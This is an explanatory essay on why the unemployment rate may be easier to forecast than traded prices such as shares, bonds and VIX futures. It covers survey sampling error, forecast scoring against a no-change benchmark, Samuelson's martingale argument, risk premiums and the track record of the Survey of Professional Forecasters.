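# Forecasting unemployment and forecasting asset prices: how far they differ, and the record for each

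## What is being forecast, and how is forecasting skill measured?

Economic forecasters predict two kinds of number, traded prices and official statistics. A traded price is the price of something that people can buy now and sell later, such as a share, a currency or a bond. An official statistic is a figure that a public agency estimates and publishes on a schedule, such as gross domestic product (GDP, a country's total output), consumer prices or the unemployment rate. Banks, central banks and university economists forecast both kinds, often with similar models.

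Traders who expect a share to rise buy it now, which pushes the price up immediately, but nobody can move the unemployment rate by trading on a forecast. This plausibly makes unemployment easier to forecast, and we can test the idea against decades of published forecasts. The test is difficult because the unemployment rate contains a good deal of random error, and because people can score very well on the most obvious measure of success without forecasting anything.

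### Where the two numbers come from

A share price is the price at which a buyer and seller last traded. It can move within seconds of news. Nobody revises it later, and it has no sampling error because the closing price is observed directly, not estimated from a sample. Because traders act on what they expect, prices are close to a martingale, a series whose expected future value, given current information, equals its current value.

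The US unemployment rate takes weeks to make. Each month the Census Bureau, on behalf of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, interviews people from a sample of about 60,000 eligible households, in person or by telephone. The questions concern a single week, generally the one containing the 12th of the month. Under the definitions that the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives in *The Employment Situation* (2026), its monthly jobs report, people aged 16 or over are unemployed if they did no work that week, were available for work, and had made specific efforts to find a job in the past four weeks. (People expecting recall from a layoff need not have looked.) Whether they draw unemployment benefit makes no difference. Then:

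unemployment rate = 100 × unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed)

Retirees, most full-time students and people who have given up looking appear in neither part of the fraction.

The Bureau then adjusts for the seasons, removing regular swings, such as the rise in teenagers entering the job market every June, so that other movements are easier to see. Finally, it rounds the rate to a tenth of a percentage point. It publishes the rate about three weeks after the survey week, according to *Federal Statistics* (2026), an audit of the jobs report by the GAO, the US Congress's watchdog agency.

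Rounding to one decimal place can make a change in the unemployment rate look larger than it is. In October 2026, the seasonally adjusted figures were 7.068 million unemployed in a labor force of 170.683 million, or 4.14%, published as 4.1%. September's rate was 4.18%, published as 4.2%. The published rate therefore fell by 0.1 percentage points, while the unrounded rate fell by 0.03. Before seasonal adjustment, the October rate was 3.9%.

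### How much of a monthly change is noise

A different 60,000 households would have given a slightly different answer. Statisticians call this sampling error and measure its typical size by the standard error. According to official guidance, when unemployment is around 6%, the 90% confidence interval for a one-month change in the rate is about ±0.3 percentage point. Considering sampling error alone, there is about a 90% chance that the true change lies within 0.3 point of the reported one.

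The band is somewhat narrower when unemployment is lower. When the rate went from 4.3% to 4.4% in September 2025, the unrounded rise was 0.12 percentage points, and it would have needed to be 0.21 to be statistically significant at the 90% level. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this example in *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate* to warn readers against taking a rise of a tenth of a point at face value. From January 2024 to March 2026, only the monthly changes in February and July 2024 were significant at that level.

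A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either way, so a threshold of 0.21 point implies a standard error of about 0.13 point. Even if true unemployment did not change from one month to the next, the published rate would typically move by about 0.13 point, because the answers came from a partly different set of people. A short-range forecaster who knew that nothing had changed, and so predicted last month's figure, would miss by that much on average.

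Forecast errors can fall somewhat below this floor of 0.13 point. As the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals*, the survey returns to the same households several times over 16 months, so the sampling errors of neighboring months are related. A forecaster with good reason to think last month's sample was too high could use that to reduce the error somewhat. But errors far below 0.13 point, month after month, would be a reason to look for a mistake in the test.

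The noise has been getting worse. The response rate fell from 87% in 2015 to 69% in 2025, according to GAO, and in April 2025 the Bureau loosened its precision requirement, so the survey now has to be able to detect a monthly change of 0.3 point rather than 0.2. One respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 twenty years ago. The Bureau of Labor Statistics told Congress in its *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) that a net change of fewer than 50 responses could move the headline rate by 0.1 point. A tenth of a percent of the labor force is about 170,000 people, or 49 respondents at 3,500 people each.

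### Consensus, surprise, nowcast

Shortly before economic data are released, news and data companies poll professional economists, and the median or mean answer is the consensus forecast. For the jobs report of December 4, 2026, EconoTimes' *U.S. November Jobs Report Expected to Show 90,000 Gain Before Fed Meeting* (2026) gave an expected unemployment rate of 4.1% and an expected gain of 90,000 in payrolls, the number of jobs in a separate survey of employers. The rate came in at 4% and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

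The surprise is the published figure minus the consensus forecast. Here it was −0.1 percentage point for unemployment and −96,000 for payrolls. The payroll surprise made the headlines, but sampling error alone could plausibly account for either one. The 90% interval for a monthly payroll change is about ±122,000.

The November survey week was long over by December 4, so the economists' consensus was a nowcast, which is an estimate of a statistic for the current or just-ended period, made before the statistic is published. Predicting next November's rate is much harder, and a track record in nowcasting is weak evidence of skill at forecasting a year ahead.

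Real-time data are the figures as they stood on the day of the forecast. The U.S. jobs report for November lowered the earlier payroll figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Testing a payroll model on the revised figures gives it information that no forecaster had in November. This is less of a problem for the unemployment rate, because revisions to it are very small.

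### Scoring a forecast

Most economic series have persistence: they tend to stay near their recent value, or to keep moving in the same direction. The simplest forecast relies on the staying near. It is the no-change forecast, also called the naïve or random-walk forecast, and it sets every future value equal to the last known one:

forecast for h periods ahead = latest known value

The usual minimum standard is the no-change forecast. It is the best possible forecast for a random walk, a series in which each step is an independent random draw averaging zero. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that any method that beats it on such a series has done so by luck. Beating it through skill requires a predictable pattern, such as changes that tend to continue. If a fraction φ of each month's change carries over into the next month and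 the rest is unpredictable, the best one-month forecast cuts the squared error of the no-change forecast by a fraction φ². The cut is 25% when half the change carries over and 1% when a tenth does.

The standard measure of accuracy is the root-mean-square error (RMSE). With e for the error, meaning the actual value minus the forecast, and n forecasts:

RMSE = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) ÷ n)

It comes in the units of the series, and squaring makes big misses count heavily. Two further measures compare a forecaster with a benchmark, for example the no-change forecast:

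relative RMSE = forecaster's RMSE ÷ benchmark's RMSE

out-of-sample R² = 1 − (sum of forecaster's squared errors ÷ sum of benchmark's squared errors)

An out-of-sample test uses data that played no part in fitting the forecasting model. For the same forecasts and benchmark, out-of-sample R² equals 1 minus the square of relative RMSE, so the two measures give the same information. A relative RMSE below 1, or an out-of-sample R² above 0, means that the forecaster beat the benchmark.

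In a made-up example, unemployment starts at 4.0%. A forecaster thinks it is drifting upward and each month predicts a rate 0.1 percentage points higher than the last figure.

| Month | Actual rate | No-change forecast | Forecaster | No-change error | Forecaster's error | Difference in squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
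| 3 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

The squared errors add up to 0.10 for the no-change forecast and 0.04 for the forecaster. The RMSEs are therefore 0.129 and 0.082 points, the relative RMSE is 0.63 and the out-of-sample R² is 0.60, so the forecaster appears much more accurate.

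The Diebold–Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, asks whether such a gap is larger than chance would produce. It works on the last column, the benchmark's squared error minus the forecaster's:

DM = average difference ÷ √(variance of the differences ÷ n)

In the example, the average is 0.01 and the variance is 0.000267, so DM is 1.5. In large samples, two equally accurate forecasters would produce a value beyond ±1.96 only about 5% of the time. A score of 1.5 falls short of that, and six months is a tiny sample. The forecaster may have spotted a trend, or unemployment may have risen by chance. For forecasts several periods ahead, the variance must also account for overlap between neighboring errors, because one unforeseen recession makes a whole run of forecasts wrong.

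### Why a good-looking chart proves nothing

The most common mistake in evaluating a forecast is to judge it by how closely it tracks the level of a series. Suppose a share starts at $100 and a coin toss decides whether it rises or falls by $1 each day for 1,000 days. Nobody can predict which way it will move. A forecast of no change is wrong by exactly $1 every day, so its average squared error is 1.

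When a price follows a random walk, R² measures forecasting skill only if it is calculated on price changes rather than price levels. In a simple example, the price rises or falls by $1 at random each day, and each day's forecast is the previous day's price. The ordinary R² compares the squared forecast errors with the variance of the price around its own average over the whole period. For a random walk with n steps of size 1, that variance is about n ÷ 6, or 167 over 1,000 days. The squared error is always 1, so the R² in levels is about 1 − 1/167, or 0.994. For daily changes, the forecast is always zero and the actual change is always $1 up or down, so the squared errors equal the squared changes and R² is 0.

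A chart of the forecast can be as misleading as the statistic. Plotted over time, a no-change forecast is the actual series shifted one day to the right, so the two lines nearly overlap and the forecast looks accurate. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that readers notice the small horizontal distance between the lines, when the forecast error is the vertical distance.

Real share prices behave much like the coin. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, forecast the next day's close of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, over about 966 trading days from September 2021 to July 2025. Their five linear regression models used the latest close and eight other inputs, including the unemployment rate. The correlation between forecast and actual index level was 0.9971 for all five regressions and 0.9973 for the no-change forecast,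 close to the value of about 0.997 that the coin-toss formula gives for 966 days. The no-change forecast also had the lowest RMSE, at 53.16 index points, compared with 54.63 to 55.19 for the regressions. A paper that reported only the correlations could have presented the regressions as highly successful, even though they were slightly less accurate than forecasting no change.

Sitaula and Opitz also measure how much bad practices can exaggerate the accuracy of neural networks. Smoothing the test prices and reporting the best of many training runs can lower the reported RMSE to 34 points when the true figure is roughly 55. Leaving out the no-change forecast then hides the problem, because readers have nothing to compare the 34 with.

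The same mistake is easy to make with unemployment. From March to October 2026 the rate stayed between 4.1% and 4.3%, so anyone who repeated the previous month's figure would have looked very accurate. Economists may well usually get unemployment right to within a tenth or two of a percentage point, but that does not show that unemployment is easier to forecast than share prices.

### What a fair comparison looks like

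An error of 53 index points and an error of 0.13 percentage point can't be compared directly because they are in different units. We can instead compare how much each forecast improves on a simple benchmark at the same horizon, using real-time data. *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Stark 2010) is a good example of how to do this. The Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) is a quarterly poll of US economic forecasters that began in 1968 and that the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs. For each past survey, Stark computed the benchmark forecasts using only the data as they stood at the time. He then reported relative RMSEs separately for the current quarter and each of the next four, with Diebold–Mariano tests.

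Even then, the benchmark can have less data than the forecasters. Panelists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) answer in the middle of the quarter, when they can already see the unemployment rate for its first month, whereas a benchmark built on quarterly averages uses data only through the previous quarter. When Stark gave the benchmark the monthly figures too, the panel's advantage in forecasting unemployment shrank considerably.

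A relative RMSE of 0.8 can be impressive or trivial, depending on the benchmark. A no-change forecast is hard to beat for the level of unemployment or of a share index, but easy to beat for quarterly GDP growth, which jumps around so much that last quarter's growth is a poor guide to this quarter's. Stark therefore also used autoregressions, which predict a series from its own past values. For share returns, researchers usually use the average past return as the benchmark.

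Sampling error also limits how well unemployment forecasts can score, mostly at short horizons. Suppose that true unemployment typically moves by 0.10 point a month and that sampling error adds an unrelated 0.13 point to the measured change. The no-change forecast then has an RMSE of about 0.16. A forecaster who predicted every true change perfectly would still have an RMSE of 0.13, which gives a relative RMSE of about 0.8 and an out-of-sample R² below 0.4. A mediocre one-month score for unemployment may therefore reflect sampling error more than a lack of skill. Sampling error cannot explain a mediocre score for share prices, which are not estimated from a survey. At a horizon of a year, when the true unemployment rate can move by a point or more, it explains little of a mediocre unemployment score either.

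## Why would a traded price be harder to forecast than the unemployment rate?

When traders expect a price to rise, they buy now, which pushes the price up sooner. Economists usually credit the formal version of this idea to Paul Samuelson's 1965 paper *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*. His theorem concerns futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something on a later date at a price agreed now. It shows that changes in the price of a futures contract are unpredictable even when the price of the item being traded is highly predictable.

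### Samuelson's argument

One example of a traded price is the price of a futures contract for wheat to be delivered next May. Nobody yet knows X, the price of wheat in May, but traders can estimate it from the weather, the size of the harvest and so on. We assume for now that they ignore risk and interest.

1. If the futures price today is below traders' best estimate of X, buying the contract makes money on average. Traders buy, and the price rises. If it is above the estimate, they sell. The price settles where it equals today's estimate of X.
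2. The same thing will happen tomorrow, so tomorrow's futures price will equal tomorrow's estimate of X.
3. Forecasting tomorrow's futures price therefore means forecasting tomorrow's estimate of X. The best forecast of that is today's estimate. Someone who knew today that they would raise their estimate by ten cents tomorrow ought to raise it now.
4. So the expected change in the futures price is zero.

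Write F for the futures price and Eₜ for the expected value given what traders know on day t. Then:

Eₜ[Fₜ₊₁] = Eₜ[Eₜ₊₁[X]] = Eₜ[X] = Fₜ

This makes the futures price a martingale. The middle step uses the law of iterated expectations, a standard rule of probability. Step 1 is the only economic claim in the argument, and it is the part that can be disputed.

None of the steps requires X itself to be hard to predict. *Do Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly?* (Aragon, Mehra and Wahal, 2018) quotes Samuelson's own example of wheat. Everybody in the wheat business knows that the spot price (the price for immediate delivery) generally rises from the July harvest until the following spring, then drops in June. But someone who buys the May contract in December gains nothing from the seasonal rise, because the contract's December price already allows for it. Buying actual wheat in December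 and storing it until May isn't an easy profit either, because storage costs money.

Samuelson extended the theorem to shares in *Proof That Properly Discounted Present Values of Assets Vibrate Randomly* (1973). A share amounts to a bundle of claims on future dividends, and its price is the expected value of those dividends, discounted for the time until they are paid. Each claim behaves like a futures contract, and so does the bundle, except that investors require a return for holding it. The forecast for a share is therefore steady growth at that required rate, after allowing for dividends. This holds for any pattern of dividends that investors understand, even if the economy behind them does not move randomly.

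### A contract on the unemployment rate

Suppose that unemployment is 6%, that its long-run average is 4.5%, and that on average 97% of any gap between the two remains a month later. These numbers are invented, but they describe a series that drifts slowly back to normal after a recession. The forecast for twelve months ahead is:

4.5 + (6 − 4.5) × 0.97¹² = 5.54

Suppose somebody sells a contract that pays, in twelve months, one dollar for each percentage point of unemployment. This contract is made up, but people do trade contracts on official unemployment figures. If traders know the formula and ignore risk and interest, the contract costs $5.54 today.

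They expect unemployment to be 4.5 + 1.5 × 0.97, or about 5.96%, next month. The contract will then have eleven months left, and the forecast from that point is 4.5 + 1.455 × 0.97¹¹, which is 5.54% again.

| Months from now | Expected unemployment rate (%) | Expected price of the contract ($) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 5.54 |
| 1 | 5.96 | 5.54 |
| 3 | 5.87 | 5.54 |
| 6 | 5.75 | 5.54 |
| 12 | 5.54 | 5.54 |

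The contract price will still move, but only on news. If next month's rate comes in at 6.1%, traders revise their forecast and the price goes to $5.64. If the rate stays at 6%, the price rises to $5.57, because traders had expected a small fall. If the rate falls exactly as they expected, the price does not change.

How much better than the no-change forecast is the formula? Call the share of the gap that remains at a given horizon k. Averaged over many months, the squared error of the no-change forecast is 2V(1 − k), where V is the variance of unemployment around its long-run average. The formula's squared error is V(1 − k²). Dividing one by the other gives (1 + k) ÷ 2, so:

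out-of-sample R² = (1 − k) ÷ 2

At twelve months k is 0.69 and the R² is 15%. At one month k is 0.97 and the R² is only 1.5%. For the contract price, the R² is zero at every horizon. The theory does predict that unemployment is easier to forecast than a claim on it, but with these numbers the advantage is modest at a year and close to invisible at a month, even for a forecaster who has exactly the right formula. (Real unemployment may have other patterns that help, such as rises that tend to continue.)

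### "If you could forecast unemployment, you would be rich"

A lack of rich unemployment forecasters doesn't show that nobody can forecast unemployment, as the contract illustrates.

A forecaster in the example correctly expects unemployment to fall by almost half a point over the year. To make money from the fall itself, she would need someone to pay $6.00 for a contract worth $5.54. Nobody will, because the other traders have the same forecast. She could trade shares or bonds instead, but investors in those markets have also read that unemployment will probably fall.

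She makes money only if she disagrees with the market and is right. Suppose she has worked out that only 95% of the gap remains each month, while everyone else believes 97% does. Her forecast is 5.31, so she sells the contract at $5.54 and expects to make 23 cents. Her selling pushes the price down towards $5.31, and the more money she trades with, the less of the 23 cents is left.

The objection confuses two benchmarks. Beating a no-change forecast of unemployment earns nothing if everybody else can beat it too. Making money requires beating the forecast already reflected in the price, which is much harder, so a forecaster can have a respectable record on unemployment without being rich.

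The objection has some force against the stronger claim that someone can regularly predict how the jobs report will differ from the consensus forecast. Share and bond prices often jump when the two differ, so she could profit by trading just before the release. If she claims a large edge but has made no money, some suspicion is reasonable. A small edge is more believable, because trading costs could easily cancel out the profit.

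### A real case: the VIX

The VIX comes close to what a proper test of Samuelson's theorem needs, which is a predictable number that nobody can buy directly but that has a large futures market. It is an index of how much the S&P 500 is likely to fluctuate over the next 30 days, calculated from the prices of options (rights to buy or sell at a fixed price). Nobody can buy the VIX today and sell it next month, because next month's index will be calculated from different options. But futures on it have traded since March 2004.

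The VIX is also fairly predictable. It leaps in a crisis and then subsides. Hu and Jacobs (2026), in *Expected and Realized Returns on Volatility*, model it with the same kind of formula as the unemployment example:

expected VIX = long-run mean + (VIX now − long-run mean) × e^(−κ × time)

Here κ is the speed at which the gap closes. Using daily data from 1990 to 2022, they estimate a long-run mean of 19.7 and a κ of 5.58 a year, so half of any gap disappears in about six weeks, compared with nearly two years in the unemployment example. About 63% of a gap is left after a month, so if their formula were exactly right, its one-month forecasts of the VIX would beat the no-change forecast with an R² of about 19%.

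Aragon and colleagues tested whether this predictability carries over to VIX futures, using data from 2004 to 2017. They regressed the nearest contract's daily, weekly and monthly returns on the previous level of the VIX. They also tried the VIX relative to its long-run average and to its average over the past three years. A high VIX did not predict falling futures prices, as it would have if traders had failed to allow for its tendency to return to normal. None of the estimated effects was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the VIX explained at most 1.1% of the variation in returns.

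They also tried trading on it, buying futures when the VIX was more than one standard deviation below its historical average, selling them when it was more than one above, and holding each position for 22 trading days. The strategy lost an average of 0.06% a day, or 0.08% with a three-year average, and neither loss was distinguishable from zero. Results were similar for the European equivalent of the VIX.

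This is good evidence for the central claim, that a forecast of the VIX is not a forecast of its futures price. It applies less well to unemployment, though, because the VIX is itself calculated from market prices, and professionals trade tens of thousands of its futures contracts daily. In a thinly traded market on an official statistic, the price might reflect the forecast less fully.

Aragon and colleagues found that the level of the VIX does not usefully improve on the average loss as a forecast of VIX futures returns. Their conclusion that the futures prices "are themselves unpredictable" is too strong if taken literally, because the futures lost 4.9% a month on average in their data, while a martingale has an expected change of zero. With hindsight, predicting that loss every month would have cut the squared error of a no-change forecast by about 5%.

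### Risk premiums

Buyers of VIX futures lose money on average because the futures work as insurance. They pay off when share prices crash. A one-month contract returned 354% in March 2020, according to Hu and Jacobs. Investors who own shares will pay more than the expected value for that protection, just as homeowners do for fire insurance. The sellers earn the difference, a risk premium, for taking on the risk of a crash.

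Step 1 of Samuelson's argument assumed this away. With a risk premium, the futures price is:

futures price = expected value + what buyers pay for protection

A contract on unemployment would probably have a risk premium too. Recessions are bad for shares and wages, so a contract that pays more when unemployment is high is useful to own. Suppose buyers will pay $5.70 for a contract with an expected payout of $5.54. Its price should then drift down by about 16 cents over the year, and anyone could forecast that drift without knowing more than the market. Reading the $5.70 price as the market's forecast of unemployment would overstate that forecast by 0.16 points.

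A trading strategy can earn a risk premium that looks like forecasting skill. Aragon and colleagues tested momentum strategies, which buy futures after they have risen and sell them after they have fallen. With a three-month lookback and a three-month holding period, the strategy made 2.18% a month. These futures usually lose money, so they had usually just fallen, and the strategy bet on a fall 73% of the time. It was mostly collecting insurance premiums. Subtracting the average return on the futures turns the gain into a loss of 0.39% a month, or 0.88% after trading costs.

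A constant premium only adds a drift, but a premium that varies can make some of the variation in returns predictable. The premium on VIX futures seems to vary. Hu and Jacobs divide their forecast of the VIX by the futures price to get an expected return, then compare it with the futures' actual returns between 2004 and 2022. The expected return explained 3.65% of the variation in returns over one month and 33.6% over three years. It became more negative after volatility jumped, presumably because insurance costs more when people are frightened.

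These results can be reconciled with those of Aragon and colleagues. The level of the VIX is public and already in the futures price, so it doesn't help with forecasting on its own. Hu and Jacobs instead use the gap between their forecast and the futures price, which estimates the premium itself. The 3.65% is the more reliable of their figures, because their sample holds fewer than seven non-overlapping three-year periods and the R² rises almost automatically with the horizon when the predictor is persistent.

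Risk may not be the whole explanation. Cheng (2020), in *Volatility markets underreacted to the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, argues that VIX futures were too cheap in late February and early March 2020, and that investors could have known this from signals available at the time. Those who bought in late February and held through March would have made a lot of money. One extreme episode is weak evidence, but Cheng describes it as an example of a broader pattern of underreaction. Van Tassel (2020), in *The Law of One Price in Equity Volatility Markets*, also documents VIX futures prices that were inconsistent with closely related prices, which should not happen if traders always correct mispricing immediately.

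### Days and decades

How much these premiums matter depends on the horizon. Suppose investors expect a share index to return 8% a year, and that the unpredictable part of its movement is typically 16% a year. The expected part grows in proportion to time and the unpredictable part only with its square root:

| Horizon | Expected change | Typical unpredictable change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.03% | 1% |
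| 1 year | 8% | 16% |
| 10 years | 80% | 51% |

(The figures ignore compounding.) Over a day, the expected return is tiny compared with random price movements, so a forecast of no change is close to the best possible. Over ten years, the expected return is large enough to make that forecast very poor.

Sims (1980), in *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices*, proves a general version of this. In a competitive market without frictions such as trading costs, the unpredictable share of a price change approaches 100% as the interval gets shorter, even if investors dislike risk. Sims concludes that tests on short intervals are the right way to check whether a market is working, but that passing them does not justify forecasting no change over the long term.

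He illustrates it with the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills from 1949 to 1979. Adding past share prices to the forecasting equation reduced the typical error of a one-month forecast by only 5%, so someone who looked only one month ahead might have left them out. But the effect of a jump in share prices built up and eventually moved the forecast path for the bill rate a lot.

Unpredictable daily price changes are weak evidence that a price is right. Sims also points out that any smooth weighted average of expected future values behaves like a martingale over short intervals, whatever the weights. A market could give far too much weight to next year's profits and far too little to those of the decade after, and its daily price changes would still be nearly impossible to predict.

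The horizon matters for unemployment forecasts too, as the example showed, so comparing daily forecasts of share prices with annual forecasts of unemployment would exaggerate the difference between them.

### Somebody has to do the forecasting

Samuelson's argument also assumes that traders know the best available forecast. But good forecasts cost money, because someone has to buy the data and build the model, and they will only do so if it pays.

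Grossman and Stiglitz argue in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices cannot reflect all information when research costs money. If they did, a trader who paid for research would do no better than one who just looked at the price, so everyone would stop paying. But then prices would reflect no research, and someone could profit by paying for it again.

Their way out is a model in which prices reflect information only partly. Traders can pay a cost c to learn something about an asset's future return, or save the money and infer what they can from the price. The price is an imperfect guide because the supply of the asset also fluctuates at random, so an uninformed trader cannot tell whether a high price means good news or a shortage. Traders switch between paying and not paying until both groups are equally well off. At that point:

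squared error of informed traders ÷ squared error of uninformed traders = e^(−2ac)

where a measures how much traders dislike risk. If a × c is 0.05, the informed traders' squared error is about 10% lower. They do forecast returns better than someone who only reads the price, and their extra profit just covers the cost of the research (including the risk). As information gets cheaper, the advantage shrinks towards zero.

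In this model, prices stay just as informative when there is more random noise in the market. The noise obscures what informed traders know, but it also makes research more profitable, so more traders pay for it, and the two effects exactly cancel. The exact cancellation depends on particular assumptions about preferences and probabilities, and Grossman and Stiglitz say they could not prove their conjectures in general. The basic contradiction does not depend on those assumptions.

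We should therefore expect asset prices to be slightly predictable, mostly for people who have paid for information. Academic forecasts usually apply a standard model to public information, and Grossman and Stiglitz would probably expect such forecasts to earn no profit. The same method can be adequate for unemployment, because an unemployment forecast does not become useless when others have it. How predictable share and currency prices actually are has to be measured from data.

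### A series that nobody trades

Things that aren't traded can also be hard to predict. Household consumption is an example, or nearly one. Nobody buys and sells total consumption as an asset, yet there is a good theoretical reason for changes in it to be unpredictable.

Hall (1978), in *Stochastic Implications of the Life Cycle-Permanent Income Hypothesis*, starts from the idea that people prefer steady spending and plan it around the income they expect over their lifetime. Someone who learns in June that she will get a raise in January starts spending more in June. When January comes, her income jumps but her spending doesn't, because she has already allowed for the raise. Her spending changes only when she learns something new. With a constant real interest rate and some simplifying assumptions about preferences, this gives:

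consumption next period = λ × consumption this period + surprise

where λ is a constant that allows for a trend. Nothing else known today should help to predict the next period's consumption, including income.

Hall tested this on postwar US data. Once he accounted for current consumption, past income indeed added almost nothing to forecasts of future consumption. Past changes in share prices did improve the forecasts somewhat, which contradicts the theory.

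Later tests were less favorable to the theory. In his review of them, *Consumption* (1987), Hall reports that Marjorie Flavin included more past values of income and found enough predictive power to reject the theory. In a study of food spending by individual US families, Hall and Frederic Mishkin estimated that about 20% of consumption follows current income, probably because some families cannot borrow and so cannot spend a raise before they receive it. *A Reappraisal of Recent Tests of the Permanent Income Hypothesis* reexamined Hall's original data and found that percentage changes in income do help to predict percentage changes in consumption. Hall concludes that consumption is fairly close to a random walk but fails the formal tests.

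Even so, consumption is hard enough to forecast to show that trading isn't essential. The difficulty arises when people set today's value according to what they expect later, as traders do with a share price and households do, less completely, with their spending.

Unemployment is different in this respect, though perhaps not completely. Employers hire and fire partly on what they expect, which should bring some foreseeable changes forward. But people who lose their jobs in a recession count as unemployed until they find work or stop looking, which can take a long time even when everyone agrees that a recovery has started. The unemployment rate can therefore be 6% while every forecaster expects 5.5% in a year, and no one can make money by moving it to 5.5% sooner.

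## Do the same forecasters do better on unemployment than on market prices?

Every quarter, the economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) forecast both the unemployment rate and the yield on 10-year US Treasury bonds on one questionnaire. Because the same group makes both forecasts, a difference in accuracy can't be due to one set of forecasters being cleverer or better informed. In the decades before 2008, the panel clearly beat the no-change forecast for unemployment a year ahead, but not for the bond yield.

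A Treasury bond is a loan to the US government. Its yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until the government repays it, so the yield falls when the price rises. Samuelson's argument therefore limits how far anyone can foresee a change in the yield. If everyone expected the 10-year yield to go from 4% to 5% over the next year, bondholders would expect to lose about 7% of the price and collect only 4% in interest, so they would sell now and push the yield up immediately. Small expected changes can persist, because they make bonds only slightly more or less attractive than other investments.

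### The panel's record

Stark scored the panel's forecasts for the current quarter and the next four, from 1985 to 2007 for unemployment and from 1993 to 2007 for the bond yield. Both series are quarterly averages, and the no-change forecast repeats the previous quarter's average. Stark refitted the autoregressions every quarter on the latest 15 years of data. One version of them also used the monthly figures that the panelists could already see.

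The panel's results for unemployment were:

| Quarters ahead | RMSE (percentage points) | Relative to no-change | Relative to autoregression | Relative to autoregression with monthly data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

And for the 10-year Treasury yield:

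| Quarters ahead | RMSE (percentage points) | Relative to no-change | Relative to autoregression | Relative to autoregression with monthly data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

For unemployment, the panel's RMSE was roughly 25% to 40% lower than those of the no-change forecast and the simple autoregressions. Each difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in a Diebold–Mariano test, including those with the model that had monthly data. For the bond yield, the panel beat the no-change forecast only for the current quarter and the next one. At two to four quarters ahead, the differences could easily be due to chance.

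The contrast is starker in the out-of-sample R² against a no-change forecast, which four quarters ahead is 40% for unemployment and −4% for the yield. The two series moved by similar amounts, with the no-change forecast missing by about 0.75 percentage points on unemployment and 0.96 on the yield, so the gap isn't due to yields moving far more.

The panel beat the autoregressions on the yield by 13% to 18% at four quarters, but this shows little skill, because those models did worse than a no-change forecast. A model fitted to the previous 15 years will usually predict some return towards the average of those years. In the 1990s that would have meant a return towards the much higher yields of the 1980s, which plausibly explains why the models did badly. The no-change forecast is the right standard here, and the panel did not meet it.

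### What the first month's figure is worth

For the current quarter, the panel's score looks better for the bond yield (0.42) than for unemployment (0.58), the opposite of what we would expect from Samuelson's argument. This is because the panel has a head start over the no-change benchmark. When the panelists answer in mid-February, January's figures are already out.

We can work out how much this head start is worth to someone with no forecasting skill at all. Suppose that unemployment follows a random walk from month to month, and that this person predicts January's rate for every future month. Her error for the first-quarter average is:

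(2 × February's change + March's change) ÷ 3

If each monthly change has a variance of 1, the variance of her error is (4 + 1) ÷ 9, or 5/9. The benchmark's error depends on all the changes from November to March, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, again divided by 3, so its variance is 19/9. Her relative RMSE is therefore √(5/19), or 0.51, even though she has not predicted any of the changes.

The same calculation works for later quarters. The bond yield moves daily, so suppose the forecaster follows it until the end of January and then assumes it stays at that level.

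| Quarters ahead | Unemployment: panel | Unemployment: no skill, January known | Bond yield: panel | Bond yield: no skill, January known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.93 |

If yields were a random walk, the panel did slightly worse at every horizon than someone who just looked up the latest yield. No skill is needed to explain the 0.42, however impressive it looks. For unemployment in the current quarter, the panel also did no better than someone who just looked up the latest figure, although sampling error makes a single month's figure a less reliable guide than the calculation assumes. From the next quarter onwards the panel did much better, and its advantage grew with the horizon until it leveled off.

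Unlike a random walk, unemployment tends to keep moving in one direction, so recent figures are more valuable. In the extreme case of a perfectly steady trend, repeating January's rate would score 0.67 one quarter ahead and 0.87 four quarters ahead. The panel's 0.69 for the next quarter might then reflect little more than up-to-date data, but that would not explain its 0.77 for a year ahead.

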